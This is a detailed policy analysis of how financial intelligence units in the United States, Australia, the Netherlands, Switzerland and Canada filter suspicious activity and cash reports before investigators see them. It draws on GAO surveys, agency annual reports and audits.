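The best evidence for open access is a survey in GAO's 2020 report. Between November 2019 and March 2020, GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies about their work from 2015 through 2018, and about 57% responded. GAO estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations had used the reports for them. The corresponding shares were 59% for starting investigations and 44% for prosecutions, though prosecutors may undercount if they don't know that a report led to their evidence.

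Users found the reports helpful for ruling people out as well as finding them. About 61% of those who used the reports in investigations had at least occasionally found one that helped to end an inquiry or narrow its scope. A closed unit might never send such a report, because it weakens the case against a suspect.

At least 74% of the reports' users told GAO that they had no other source for the same information or only a less efficient one. Without the reports, an investigator might have to use surveillance or informants to find out where a suspect banks, then subpoena the records. If those records point to a second bank, the investigator needs another subpoena. An official at one agency said the whole process takes weeks to months. With a suspicious activity report, the investigator knows the bank from the start.

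Another, more general argument for letting investigators search is that how much a report matters often depends on facts only they have. A FinCEN analyst might see nothing special in one of the foreign companies that paid the bakery, even though a customs agent has been watching that company for a year. A closed unit could make that connection only if the agent told it about the company, and agencies don't always want to share names from an open investigation.

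The survey probably makes the system look better than it is. The six agencies were the database's main users in 2018, so their staff are not typical of American police, and people who value the reports may have been more willing to answer. Respondents were also assessing their own habits about a year after the period in question had ended.

Their answers differed a great deal by type of crime. Of those who worked on fraud, 89% had used the reports for it, as had 86% of those who worked on money laundering. The figure was 27% for human trafficking and 14% for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. One likely reason for the low trafficking figure is that the form had no separate category for human trafficking until 2018. Without one, investigators had to guess which words a bank might have used, and banks described similar activity in different terms, so investigators could miss relevant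 reports even with access to the database.

### Most cash reports go unopened

GAO's 2024 report covers only threshold reports on cash, which Americans call currency transaction reports. Financial institutions filed more than 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. In that time, law enforcement agencies opened about 9 million, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's portal, and they opened fewer than 1% three or more times. Agencies review suspicious activity reports much more often.

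The 5.4% figure also leaves out the copies that some agencies hold. GAO could include those only for 2023, when agencies opened around 4 million of the cash reports from the previous ten years, or less than 3%. This share is lower because it counts only one year of use. A complete count for the decade would be higher than 5.4%, but nobody has the data.

Yet GAO estimated, from a survey of all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access (60% replied), that 96% of them used cash reports and 91% found them important. Both findings can be true because investigators use the reports somewhat like a telephone directory, in which most entries go unread but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will need. Officials at one agency also found it useful to learn that a search had no matches.

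Cash reports may also work without anyone reading them. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the $10,000 limit and act to avoid it. Many split their cash into smaller deposits. This practice, known as "structuring", is itself a crime, and banks must report it as suspicious. From 2019 to 2023, banks reported more than 900,000 instances a year.

However, an estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports in place of cash reports, and 64% thought this would have been about as efficient. In 2023, agencies opened 9.8% of recent cash reports from money transmitters, currency exchanges and similar businesses, but only 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. GAO concluded that FinCEN could do without many cash reports with little harm to investigations. IRS-CI disagreed and warned that a higher reporting threshold would seriously harm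 its work.

### Searches, matches and results

FinCEN defends open access with figures from the agencies that use it most. According to FinCEN, IRS-CI searched the data in 94% of its cases in fiscal 2025. IRS-CI ran more than 3.9 million searches, more than all users of BSA Search combined. Of the investigations it opened, 11.7% began with a report from the database.

The 11.7% is the most informative of these numbers because it is the share of new IRS-CI investigations that the reports started. Suspicious activity reports started about 10% and cash reports about 1%. For an agency that specialises in financial crime, 10% is a respectable share, and a filter that held back those reports would have done real harm. But we can't tell from this figure how many of them a competent analyst would have passed on anyway.

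The search figure is much weaker evidence. Any careful investigator will search a free and convenient database, and the figure doesn't show how many searches turned up anything useful.

Matches have a similar problem, because people who handle a lot of cash appear in cash reports whether or not they commit crimes. The main subject appeared in a cash report in two thirds of the investigations IRS-CI opened in fiscal 2025, but cash reports started only about 1% of those investigations. FinCEN also points to a 98% conviction rate in cases where the main subject had a report on file, but it gives no rate for the other cases, so we can't tell whether the reports made any difference.

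A match between a search and a report can mean little. GAO found that agencies opened 52% of the cash reports that named more than 50 people or businesses, but only 2.3% of cash reports overall. Reports with more names come up in more searches, and some officials found the ones with this many names hard to interpret and prone to false matches.

The FBI's figures are of the same kind. In fiscal 2025 it arrested 5,957 people with ties to reports in the database, and 2,795 people with such ties were convicted. It linked 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime, and 15.1% of its international terrorism investigations, to suspicious activity or cash reports. FBI software routinely compares the reports with open cases, so a link may mean only that the same name appears in both. Across the five programmes for which FinCEN gives numbers, FBI subjects appeared in about 20,000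 suspicious activity reports, equal to roughly 0.4% of a year's intake. The great majority of reports therefore do not concern anyone the FBI is investigating in those programmes, though other agencies will have found uses for some of them.

Most agencies can't offer even this much. GAO found in 2022 that agencies struggled to link reports to results, and some were unsure what counted as "using" a report. In its 2024 survey, GAO estimated that only 13% of agencies tracked their use of cash reports. Of the 23 that explained how they tracked use, two mentioned results.

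About 1,400 people completed FinCEN's user survey in fiscal 2025, and 91% of those who search the data found the results valuable. But FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80% and that it has not checked how non-respondents differ. GAO had earlier judged these surveys unreliable. In the 2025 survey, 86% said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. That figure isn't comparable with the 11.7% from IRS-CI, because a user who has opened one case with the help of a report can answer yes, however many other cases began in some other way.

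### Changing what banks file

Because agencies can search everything FinCEN receives, the main way to reduce what they see is to have banks report less. Recent reforms have mostly tried to do that. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports, telling banks that a cash transaction close to $10,000 does not require a report unless the bank has reason to suspect an attempt to avoid the limit. Banks also do not have to write down why they decided against filing, or do a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued.

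None of this changed the law, but a bank that files mainly to protect itself from its regulator now has less reason to file. That could affect a large category of reports, since structuring appeared in 1.25 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, about a quarter of the total, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*.

Proposals from 2026 go further in the same direction. Morrison Foerster describes rules proposed in April and July that would have banks concentrate on their riskier customers and regulators on serious or systemic failures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the department is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). FinCEN once estimated that if the thresholds had been twice as high in 2018,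 banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports and 21% fewer suspicious activity reports.

Some changes do not reduce reporting. In September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order that requires money transmitters and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. In a joint statement with regulators that month, it said that a bank may tell a customer that it has restricted an account because of suspected fraud, and may discuss the transactions, but still may not reveal that it has filed a report.

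These measures do not change which agencies can search the reports. Their drawback, compared with a filter inside FinCEN, is that a report a bank never files cannot become useful later.

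## How much does AUSTRAC filter before Australian agencies see a report?

AUSTRAC, like FinCEN, filters very little. It decides which officials may use its database, but those officials have direct access to every transaction and suspicion that businesses report (AUSTRAC, 2024). In the year to June 2025, 4,801 users at 42 outside agencies ran more than 10 million searches, while AUSTRAC's own analysts sent out 507 intelligence products.

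Businesses filed 452,951 suspicious activity reports (called suspicious matter reports in Australia) that year, 19% more than the year before (AUSTRAC, 2025). They also filed 2 million threshold reports on cash and 232 million reports of international transfers, which they must report whatever the amount. That is more than eight transfer reports for every resident of Australia. Only about one in 500 of all these reports was filed because of a suspicion. If the invented bakery were in Perth, its payments from abroad would be in the database even if nobody at the bank had found them suspicious.

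### Collecting reports and punishing those who don't file

AUSTRAC also enforces Australia's rules against money laundering. In 2024–25 it supervised 19,374 businesses, including banks, casinos, bookmakers, bullion dealers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It checks whether they identify their customers and report their suspicions, and it can fine them or take them to court. AUSTRAC needs these reports for its intelligence work, and it can penalise a business that files too few or files them late.

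Businesses have a reason to report when in doubt, because they can be penalised for reporting late, while a pointless report takes little more than the time to write it. In February 2025, AUSTRAC issued infringement notices worth $75,120 to Cointree, a cryptocurrency business, for allegedly filing suspicious activity reports late.

AUSTRAC does not want pointless reports. Its *Cost to small business* (2026), a brief prepared for parliamentary hearings that February, mentions an offer to the Treasurer and the finance minister to cut the number of reports that add little to intelligence. Businesses will find it hard to report what is useful and leave out the rest, because they seldom know which suspicions will turn out to matter. Because AUSTRAC does not filter reports, one that a bank files only to protect itself turns up in investigators' searches along with the rest.

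We can't tell how much of the 19% rise came from fear of penalties. The risk of a penalty was low for most businesses. AUSTRAC had nine enforcement investigations in 2024–25, down from 402 the year before, because it stopped pursuing small cases over annual compliance reports and concentrated on large ones, such as its court action against the online betting company Entain.

An advantage of the double role is that AUSTRAC can act on what it learns without waiting for the police. In September 2024 it set up a taskforce on crypto ATMs, machines where people can exchange cash for cryptocurrency. The taskforce linked about 85% of transactions by the customers it investigated to crime, though these customers had been selected for investigation and don't represent users in general. AUSTRAC referred more than 100 likely victims or perpetrators to law enforcement. It also capped cash deposits and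 withdrawals at $5,000, made operators display scam warnings and refused to renew one operator's registration. A unit with no regulatory powers would have had to persuade another agency to impose these measures.

A government bill introduced in March 2026 would extend these powers by letting AUSTRAC's chief executive restrict or ban high-risk products and services, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *2026 Reforms to the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006* (2026).

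### Who may search, and for what purpose

Australia's main money laundering law, the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act, lets AUSTRAC's chief executive authorise "specified officials" of any federal, state or territory agency to access "specified" information (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026, version in force on 4 June 2026). The chief executive could therefore keep parts of the database from some agencies, but AUSTRAC's own description suggests that it has opened all the reports to its partners.

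According to the amendment history in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006* (2025), these rules date from a 2020 act, and the large reform act of 2024 did not amend the section on authorising users. AUSTRAC explains in its guidance for applicants that since June 2021 any government agency in Australia may request access, including those not on the earlier list of designated agencies.

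An agency that wants access applies to AUSTRAC and signs a memorandum of understanding on security and information handling. The head of a state or territory agency must also promise in writing to follow the federal privacy principles. Approved officials then search and analyse the data with a suite of tools called the Analyst Workbench.

They may search for any purpose that belongs to their agency's work, even one unrelated to money laundering. The heaviest users in 2024–25 were the Department of Home Affairs, the Australian Federal Police and the tax office. A tax officer could look up the baker over an ordinary tax matter. Australian banks therefore lack the assurance that early supporters of a buffer wanted for them, that their reports would be used only in cases of money laundering and terrorist financing.

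An official may share information from the database with an official at any other Australian government agency if it concerns the recipient's work, so agencies beyond the 42 with search access can also learn what a report contains. AUSTRAC exchanged information with 102 foreign units in 2024–25, but it does not control every disclosure abroad. The heads of certain Australian agencies may send its information to a foreign government themselves if that government undertakes to keep it confidential and use it only for the agreed purpose.

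The law is much stricter about using reports in court. Courts can't admit a suspicious activity report, or testimony that one exists, as evidence except in a few proceedings, mostly over breaches of the act. Police therefore have to treat the report as a lead and get their evidence elsewhere. Reports of international transfers don't have this protection, so prosecutors could use a record of the bakery's payments from abroad in court.

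An official who searches the database without permission, or misuses its information, faces up to two years in prison. But the part of the act that governs access does not require anyone to audit searches. AUSTRAC counts each agency's searches, so it has records it could check, and its memoranda with agencies may provide for checks. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees the intelligence agencies, may see any of AUSTRAC's information. AUSTRAC's chief executive must consult the Information Commissioner on privacy matters and take privacy into account, though failing to do so does not make a decision invalid.

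### What AUSTRAC counts as an outcome

The search total is a poor measure of how useful the database is. AUSTRAC counts each search event, including every time a user filters the results, so one inquiry can count several times. By its figures, the average user ran about 2,100 searches in the year, or roughly nine each working day. This suggests searching has become routine, but the figures don't measure how often users found anything.

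AUSTRAC's survey of these users doesn't settle the matter. Of those who replied, 98% said the data had at least "somewhat of an impact" on their work, but AUSTRAC received only 64 responses, from about 1% of users. Until recently, AUSTRAC also measured how much tax the tax office recovered because of its data and intelligence. That was a harder test, though deciding how much to credit to AUSTRAC can't have been easy. AUSTRAC dropped this measure along with five others that it considered no longer relevant or not meaningful.

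The 65% success rate reported for AUSTRAC's own analysis covers its referrals to four taskforces, of which 115 out of 177 produced an outcome. An outcome is any positive action by the recipient to advance its work, such as opening a new line of inquiry, and need not involve an arrest or a charge. Readers are more likely to misread this figure than any other, because the annual report's summary page prints "65% generated outcomes" close to the 507 intelligence products. A reader could easily conclude that two thirds of those products led to something.

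Most of the successes came from the Money Laundering Taskforce, which got an outcome from 86 of its 106 referrals. The other three taskforces, which deal with foreign interference, the financing of threats such as terrorism, and serious financial crime, together got outcomes from 29 of 71, or 41%. AUSTRAC works with 15 taskforces and chose these four to indicate the value of its referrals.

AUSTRAC received specific feedback on only 151 of the 507 products. It separately counted 228 products that contained a new theme, threat or insight, and partner agencies confirmed an outcome for 115 of them (by coincidence, the same number as for the referrals). Some of the others were probably useful to people who never reported back. Like FinCEN's studies, these figures do not give a pass-through rate.

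One of AUSTRAC's products described new methods used by human traffickers and led to arrests. Another identified high-risk Australian accounts used to buy computer-generated child abuse material. A detective who searches for known suspects is unlikely to find such patterns, as the British experience also suggests. In a survey of AUSTRAC's partners, 54% of respondents said its data and intelligence had opened new lines of investigation. So central analysis seems to add something even where investigators can already read every report, although AUSTRAC's evidence for this is mainly its partners' opinions.

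### Bank staff in the same office as investigators

In 2017 AUSTRAC brought banks and police together in the Fintel Alliance, although early supporters of a buffer had expected banks to be wary of the police. The alliance now has 30 members, including major banks, money transfer companies, police forces and other government agencies. Members second staff to work side by side, and bank employees increasingly work almost full time in AUSTRAC's Sydney and Melbourne offices. In April 2025 AUSTRAC made the alliance a separate branch of its intelligence division. A senior manager from ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks, joined to help lead the alliance's work with industry and government.

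Normally a bank reports whatever looks suspicious without knowing whom the police are after. In the Fintel Alliance, information flows in both directions. Members help the federal police find fugitives wanted for crimes such as murder and drug trafficking, which requires telling bank employees whom to look for. The alliance also alerts businesses to new threats and gives its members codes to mark reports that concern its priorities. AUSTRAC received 18,791 coded reports in 2024–25, 48% more than the year before and about 4% of all suspicious activity reports. Many carried codes from earlier years, so the total is a poor guide to what the alliance was working on.

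One AUSTRAC project looked for suspicious cash deposits without relying on banks to suspect them first. AUSTRAC used legal notices to obtain data on counter and ATM cash deposits from participating banks, and specialists from AUSTRAC and the banks combined the data and built dashboards to pick out suspicious patterns. They found criminal networks that now face action from law enforcement. Pooling the data helps because someone who spreads cash across four banks may look ordinary to each of them. But it also means a person's deposits can come under scrutiny before any bank has found them suspicious.

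The alliance is evidence, though not very strong evidence, against the idea that banks will cooperate only if something separates them from the police. Its 30 members are a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the businesses AUSTRAC supervises. AUSTRAC can also sue the banks, which makes it harder to read their participation as a sign of trust.

A less visible drawback of removing the distance between banks and police is that they are less likely to reach the same suspicion about a customer independently. If a bank looked at him only because the police were interested, its report may still contain useful facts about his accounts, but its suspicion adds little to what the police already thought.

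### Businesses that never report

Even in an open database, investigators can find only what businesses file. Businesses filed an average of about 23 suspicious activity reports each in 2024–25, based on AUSTRAC's figures, but some industries hardly report at all. MLex's *Australia flags low suspicious transaction reporting in wealth sector* (2026) cites AUSTRAC's finding that 98% of wealth management businesses filed no such report in 2025. Three businesses filed more than two thirds of the sector's total.

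AUSTRAC called this level "alarmingly" low. A small wealth manager with a few long-standing clients may honestly see nothing suspicious all year, so we can't tell how many of these businesses missed something. But that is very unlikely to explain why almost an entire sector didn't report. AUSTRAC's power to impose penalties evidently did not get these businesses to report. Fear of a penalty probably most affects large banks, which expect the regulator to examine them and already file many reports.

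Many more businesses must now report. On 1 July 2026, the 2024 reforms extended the rules to lawyers, accountants, conveyancers, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, and firms that set up trusts and companies, as AUSTRAC (2025) set out in its regulatory priorities. In its corporate plan, AUSTRAC (2025) expected the number of businesses it regulates to rise from about 19,000 to more than 100,000. Finance Magnates' *AUSTRAC Names AI and Crypto as New Laundering Layers* put the number of newly regulated businesses at 80,000.

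Many of the businesses that must comply are very small. The government estimated in its impact analysis that a business with a turnover below $200,000 would spend $4,460 to set up compliance and $6,020 a year after that. AUSTRAC has published ready-made compliance programs for typical small firms and expects them to cut the initial cost to about $1,300.

There are four times as many new businesses as old ones, but the new ones may not file many reports. British lawyers and accountants have the same duty and file only about 1% of the reports there. The new Australian firms could file as few as the wealth managers do, or they could report every unusual client because they don't yet know what AUSTRAC expects. AUSTRAC redesigned its forms to get better data from them and scheduled the new versions for the day the rules took effect. FATF was due to begin its next evaluation of Australia in 2026,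 while the new firms were still learning the rules.

Unlike banks, lawyers and accountants may tell a client about a report if they do so in good faith to talk the client out of committing an offence. But their reports go into the same database as banks' reports, where officials from any of AUSTRAC's partner agencies may be able to read them.

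## How do units that withhold raw reports choose what to pass on?

The Dutch and Canadian units mostly pass on reports about people investigators are already looking at. In 2025, four fifths of the files the Dutch unit released concerned people already registered as suspects. In 2024–25, police requests prompted nearly two thirds of the Canadian unit's disclosures. The Swiss unit sends prosecutors the cases its own analysts find suspicious. Investigators in these countries can't read the raw reports, so a report about someone they have never heard of reaches them only if the unit picks it out.

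All three units hold back most of what they receive, though the exact share depends heavily on what one counts.

### How a Dutch transaction becomes suspicious

Businesses in the Netherlands report "unusual" transactions to the unit, which decides which ones are "suspicious", and investigators see only those. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* explains that a report can rest on an objective or a subjective indicator. Objective indicators are fixed rules, usually based on amounts. Credit card companies, for example, must report every payment above €15,000, much as businesses elsewhere file threshold reports. The subjective indicator requires any reporting entity to report a transaction it suspects is linked to money laundering, an underlying crime or terrorist financing, and to explain why. An "unusual" transaction may therefore be one that a bank has good reason to think is criminal,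 or just a large card payment.

In 2025, businesses reported 60% of unusual transactions under an objective indicator and 40% under the subjective one, which is suspicion. Reports under an objective indicator usually have little context and seldom give analysts a starting point for an investigation, though they can help to fill in details of a suspect's finances later. The unit's figures imply that it released about 6.5% of the transactions reported on suspicion, compared with about 0.65% of those reported under an objective indicator. The opinion of bank staff therefore matters a great deal, even though the judgement is formally left to the unit.

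The unit puts suspicious transactions into case files, which can begin in several ways:

| How the file began (2025) | Files | Transactions | Transactions per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a registered suspect | 12,143 | 47,047 | 4 |
| Request from investigators | 388 | 7,451 | 19 |
| The unit's own investigation | 2,537 | 37,545 | 15 |

Most files come from automatic matching, in which the unit compares its database with police data on suspects. Suppose a Dutch bank reports a bakery's foreign transfers in March and analysts don't act on them. If police register the baker as a suspect in a drugs case in October, the unit can then classify the same transfers as suspicious, even though nobody has learned anything new about them.

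According to FIU-the Netherlands, such files regularly reveal assets or business partners that the investigators did not know about. But police can't use them to discover a criminal they have never heard of, and an agency with direct access to the reports could have found the same transactions by searching for the suspect's name.

Investigators can also ask the unit for a targeted analysis during a criminal investigation. They made 945 requests in 2025, including 532 from the police and 203 from FIOD, the fiscal investigation service. The unit produced 388 files from requests that year. Many requests may have turned up nothing worth releasing, though some may have been combined in one file or not yet answered.

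The unit exercises most of its discretion in its own investigations, which start from intelligence, a search of the database for a particular theme, or a request from abroad. These investigations produced 17% of the files but 41% of the suspicious transactions. In one case, three banks had reported several dozen transactions by two healthcare companies, mainly because the companies made so many cash withdrawals. Analysts then put together a file that none of the banks could have assembled alone. They found that a liquidator had already established fraud by two of the people involved, that one suspect had a long criminal record, and that the companies reported very low labour costs for their profits. The Netherlands Labour Authority has since arrested several people on suspicion of laundering more than €1 million.

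Analysts can do this for only a tiny fraction of what arrives. At the end of 2025 the unit had the equivalent of 114 full-time staff, not counting external workers. It received about 27,000 new transactions for each of them that year, too many for people to have read most of them.

Releasing a file doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Since 2025, investigative teams have received automatic notifications when a file is linked to one of their cases. The unit, the police, prosecutors and FIOD are also working to improve how investigators use the files, after investigations by FATF and the Dutch audit office.

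### Why the Dutch unit releases a smaller share

The unit's totals suggest that its filter has become much tighter:

| Year | Unusual transactions reported | Declared suspicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,334,167 | 180,578 | 7.7% |
| 2024 | 3,484,373 | 118,408 | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 3,055,362 | 92,043 | 3.0% |

Part of the fall in the ratio comes from changes in what businesses report. The Dutch central bank told credit card companies to report all forms of fraud, including past cases where necessary. Their reports rose from 10,771 in 2023 to more than 420,000 in 2024, then fell to about 191,000. The number of card transactions that the unit declared suspicious and released went from 1,027 to 1,659 and then to 1,252. The share it released therefore fell from nearly 10% in 2023 to 0.4% in 2024, even though the number rose.

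Banks' reporting habits also affect the total. If a criminal takes €1,000 from a victim a hundred times, a bank is allowed to report either a single transaction of €100,000 or a hundred transactions of €1,000.

About half of the transactions reported in 2025 had no direct link to the Netherlands. For example, when a German customer buys from an Italian online shop that uses a Dutch payment company, the Dutch company must report the payment if it looks unusual. The Dutch unit shares such transactions with the units in Italy and Germany, and Dutch police may have no use for them. If we leave these transactions out of the total and assume that none of them was declared suspicious, the ratio for 2025 rises to about 6%.

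But the unit also released about half as many transactions in 2025 as in 2023. Transactions reported by banks account for nearly three quarters of that decline. FIU-the Netherlands calls the number inherently volatile and attributes part of the latest fall in its own investigations to experienced investigators leaving, new ones being trained and time spent testing new software. These explanations concern 2025, but most of the decline came in 2024.

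Suspicious transactions fell by 22% from 2024 to 2025, but files fell by only 8%. Even so, if losing a few experienced people reduces what the unit releases, it must be withholding some transactions because nobody had time to investigate them. Early supporters of a buffer wanted the unit to withhold transactions because the suspicion was weak.

### The bank's judgement replaces the unit's in 2027

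The Dutch distinction between "unusual" and "suspicious" will largely disappear on 10 July 2027, when the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation starts to apply. Businesses will then have to decide whether a transaction is suspicious, as banks in most other countries already do. The regulation keeps some threshold reports, such as those for sales of very expensive cars, yachts and aircraft, but not the general Dutch system of objective indicators.

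This change should mainly affect the 60% of transactions that businesses report under a fixed rule, rather than the 40% they already report on suspicion. If businesses had reported only on suspicion in 2025, the unit would have received about 1.2 million transactions instead of 3 million, and would have missed roughly 12,000 of the 92,043 that it declared suspicious. These are rough estimates, because banks without a fixed rule may report more on suspicion to be safe.

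The drawback is that a bank knows its customer but can't check police files. A transaction that looks harmless to the bank may involve a suspect known only to the police and the unit, and the unit can't find that match unless the bank reports the transaction. The unit will still have to choose among the reports it receives, and the regulation doesn't give Dutch detectives access to the database.

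### From a Swiss bank to a prosecutor

Switzerland's unit, the Money Laundering Reporting Office (MROS), is part of the federal police office but works independently. It received 21,087 suspicious activity reports in 2025, 39% more than the year before, according to MROS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Swiss banks must report when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion and may report on a simple suspicion. They cited the duty to report in 77% of reports and the right to report in 17%. Most of the rest came from businesses that had broken off talks with a prospective customer.

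A preliminary analysis team first checks each report and rejects some for missing or badly formatted data. It can send a simple matter straight to a prosecutor, using a template introduced in 2025 to save time. It gives the other reports to one of two teams of analysts. One handles mainly fraud and other property offences, which cantonal prosecutors deal with. The other handles matters such as bribery, organised crime and terrorism, which usually go to the federal attorney general.

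In 29% of reports, the bank could not say what crime might lie behind the money, so MROS analysts had to work it out. MROS has also noticed that the substance of reports has declined in recent years, and in 2025 it published simplified examples of typical weaknesses for banks to learn from.

If a report leaves questions open, MROS can demand more information from the bank that filed it or from another institution involved. In the bakery case, analysts could ask the bank that received the owner's onward transfers who held the account. MROS made 1,096 such requests in 2025. About 40% went to the bank that filed the report and 35% to other institutions, while information from a foreign unit prompted the remaining quarter. One in five cases that MROS forwarded to prosecutors used information obtained this way. The unit does not question the customer, so an innocent explanation that only the baker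 knows will not come out at this stage.

If the analysts find reasonable grounds for suspicion, MROS sends prosecutors an analysis report. The report may combine reports from several banks with information from Swiss and foreign authorities. Cantonal prosecutors received 90.5% of the cases in 2025 and the federal attorney general 9.5%.

If MROS has not told the bank within 40 working days that it is forwarding the information to a prosecutor, the bank may end its relationship with the customer, but must notify MROS if it does. MROS doesn't have to finish its analysis by then and can still forward the case later, so the bank can't treat silence as a sign that the customer is innocent.

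Many banks use the rule to get rid of customers. MROS received 7,770 notices of closed relationships in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2023. Only 7.6% of them concerned cases that it forwarded to prosecutors that year, so a customer may lose an account over a suspicion that MROS never passes on. Since autumn 2025, banks have also been able to announce a closure in their original report if the customer has less than 15,000 Swiss francs with them, and they did so in 1,462 reports.

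MROS had the equivalent of 57 full-time staff in 2025, with about 370 reports for each of them. That is far fewer per person than in the Netherlands, but the number of reports has nearly quadrupled since 2020. MROS is therefore testing software that scores incoming reports, and is developing a broader system to rate the risk of people, accounts, companies and transactions by set criteria. It also plans to process some types of report largely automatically, such as those about "money mules", people who let criminals move money through their accounts. The scores would help decide which reports analysts look at first. If the number of reports keeps growing faster than the staff, analysts could end up never looking at those with low scores.

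### What share does Switzerland pass on?

In 2025, MROS, the Swiss unit, received 21,087 reports and forwarded 1,375 cases. Those cases used 6,461 reports, equal to 31% of the year's intake, though some of the reports may have arrived in earlier years. Dividing cases by reports received gives 6.5%, but this is not the share of reports passed on, because a case can draw on several reports.

That figure is misleading too, because four exceptional cases absorbed about 3,500 reports. Without them, the cases used about 2,960 reports, or 14% of the intake. The result changes again if one counts only reports that arrived in 2025:

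| What is divided by the 21,087 reports received in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases forwarded | 6.5% |
| Reports used in those cases, from any year | 31% |
| The same, without the four largest cases | 14% |
| Reports used in those cases, from 2025 only | 21% |
| The same, without the four largest cases | 4% |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 31% figure shows how much of the banks' information reached prosecutors that year. The 14% figure is a better guide to what usually happens to a report (it becomes 17% if we also take the 3,500 reports out of the intake). The 4% figure is too low for that purpose, because MROS will have used more of the 2025 reports in 2026.

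MROS received 15,141 reports in 2024 and used 1,907 of them, or 12.6%, in cases it forwarded in 2025. It will have used others in cases it forwarded in 2024, so the total share of 2024 reports used must be higher than 12.6%, provided that few reports appear in more than one case.

The same figures show roughly how long reports wait. Excluding the four largest cases, about two thirds of the reports that MROS used in 2025 had arrived in an earlier calendar year. That share would be much smaller if MROS forwarded most reports within 40 working days. Some of these reports were probably waiting for an analyst, and others may have become useful only when a later report gave them context. The figures don't show how many fall into each group.

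The Swiss and Dutch rates are also closer than they seem. The Dutch 3% is a share of all reported transactions, including millions that businesses reported because a fixed rule required it, whereas Swiss banks report suspicions. The Dutch unit released 6.5% of the transactions that businesses reported on suspicion, which is a fairer comparison with the Swiss 14%, although a single Swiss report may contain many transactions.

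### Canada's legal test

Canada's unit, FINTRAC, has less freedom to choose than the others. It may disclose information to police only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the information would be relevant to investigating or prosecuting money laundering or terrorist financing. Once it reaches that conclusion, it must disclose. A similar test covers threats to national security. Information can go to the tax authority only if it also meets a test of relevance to tax offences. Canada adopted these limits partly because its constitution protects people against unreasonable searches.

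The law also limits what FINTRAC may send. The agency can disclose "designated information", which includes the names, addresses and birth dates of the people involved, their account numbers, and the dates and amounts of transactions. It can add the bank's reasons for suspicion if FINTRAC considers them relevant. If the bakery were in Toronto, police could learn who sent the money, when and how much, but they couldn't browse everything that banks had told FINTRAC about the owner.

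Police who want information about a suspect send FINTRAC a "voluntary information record" describing the person and their suspicions. FINTRAC then searches its database and applies the legal test. FINTRAC's *2024–25 Annual Report* shows how much its output depends on these records:

| What prompted the disclosure | Disclosures | Financial reports included | Reports per disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
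| A voluntary information record | 1,771 | 424,431 | 240 |
| A query from a foreign unit | 169 | 70,595 | 418 |
| FINTRAC's own initiative | 622 | 11,956 | 19 |
| Information from a foreign unit | 168 | 4,498 | 27 |

FINTRAC made 2,730 disclosures in total, its most in any year. It counts 6,236 "disclosure packages" for the same year because it often sends one disclosure to several agencies. The federal police received 2,316 of the packages. Readers comparing years or countries need to check whether a figure counts disclosures or packages.

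The disclosures that FINTRAC made on its own initiative contained only 2% of the financial reports it passed on. This is partly because police already have a list of names when they ask about a criminal network. Still, nearly all the reports that left the unit either went to someone who had asked for them or came from abroad.

Government priorities also influence the selection. As part of a national campaign against fentanyl, FINTRAC moved staff to a team that quickly produces intelligence on illicit opioids. It made 108 disclosures on the subject in 2024–25 and 73 on car theft. A report about a less urgent crime may wait longer, even when the suspicion is strong.

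### Too little and too late?

The best-known criticism of FINTRAC comes from the Cullen Commission, a public inquiry into money laundering in British Columbia. In its 2022 final report, the commission said that FINTRAC received more than 31 million reports in 2019–20 and made only 2,057 disclosures to law enforcement. It concluded that police in the province could not rely on FINTRAC for timely and useful intelligence, and recommended that British Columbia set up its own unit to gather intelligence on money laundering and investigate it.

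The filter is less tight than the comparison of 31 million reports with 2,057 disclosures suggests. Most of the 31 million were threshold reports, and one disclosure may contain hundreds of reports. FINTRAC's disclosures in 2024–25 contained 511,480 reports. If it still receives about 31 million a year, that equals 1.6% of its intake, while dividing disclosures by reports gives less than 0.01%. But the commission's complaint about timeliness doesn't depend on this ratio.

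FINTRAC gives a much more favourable account of its work. It made a third more disclosures in 2024–25 than in 2019–20, and police and security agencies described its intelligence as actionable in 96% of the feedback they sent. The threshold is low, however, because intelligence that only confirms what investigators already knew also counts as actionable. Agencies that found a disclosure useless may also have been less likely to send feedback.

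An October 2026 audit by Canada's auditor general supported the commission on speed. *Auditor general finds persistent weaknesses at Canada’s money laundering watchdog* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that FINTRAC took an average of 112 days to deliver intelligence after police or security agencies had raised a concern. The audit covered January 2023 to February 2026, and half of the recipients surveyed said the intelligence arrived too late to be useful. The Canadian Press report, *Financial intelligence watchdog plagued by delays, auditor general finds* (Duggan, 2026), says instead that the information arrived too late half the time, which is a different and harsher claim.

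These delays affected cases in which investigators had already told FINTRAC what they were looking for. A suspect can move the money many times in nearly four months. An American agent with access to FinCEN's database could have searched for the same suspect on the first day.

The audit also casts doubt on how well FINTRAC finds new cases. Only 35% of those surveyed said its proactive intelligence led to new investigations most or all of the time. Some useful disclosures may instead add to an existing investigation, and police may lack the staff to open a new one. But because Canadian police can't search the reports, proactive disclosures are the main way for them to learn of a bank's suspicion about someone they don't already know about. The auditor general had already found in 2004 that FINTRAC's intelligence rarely prompted new investigations.

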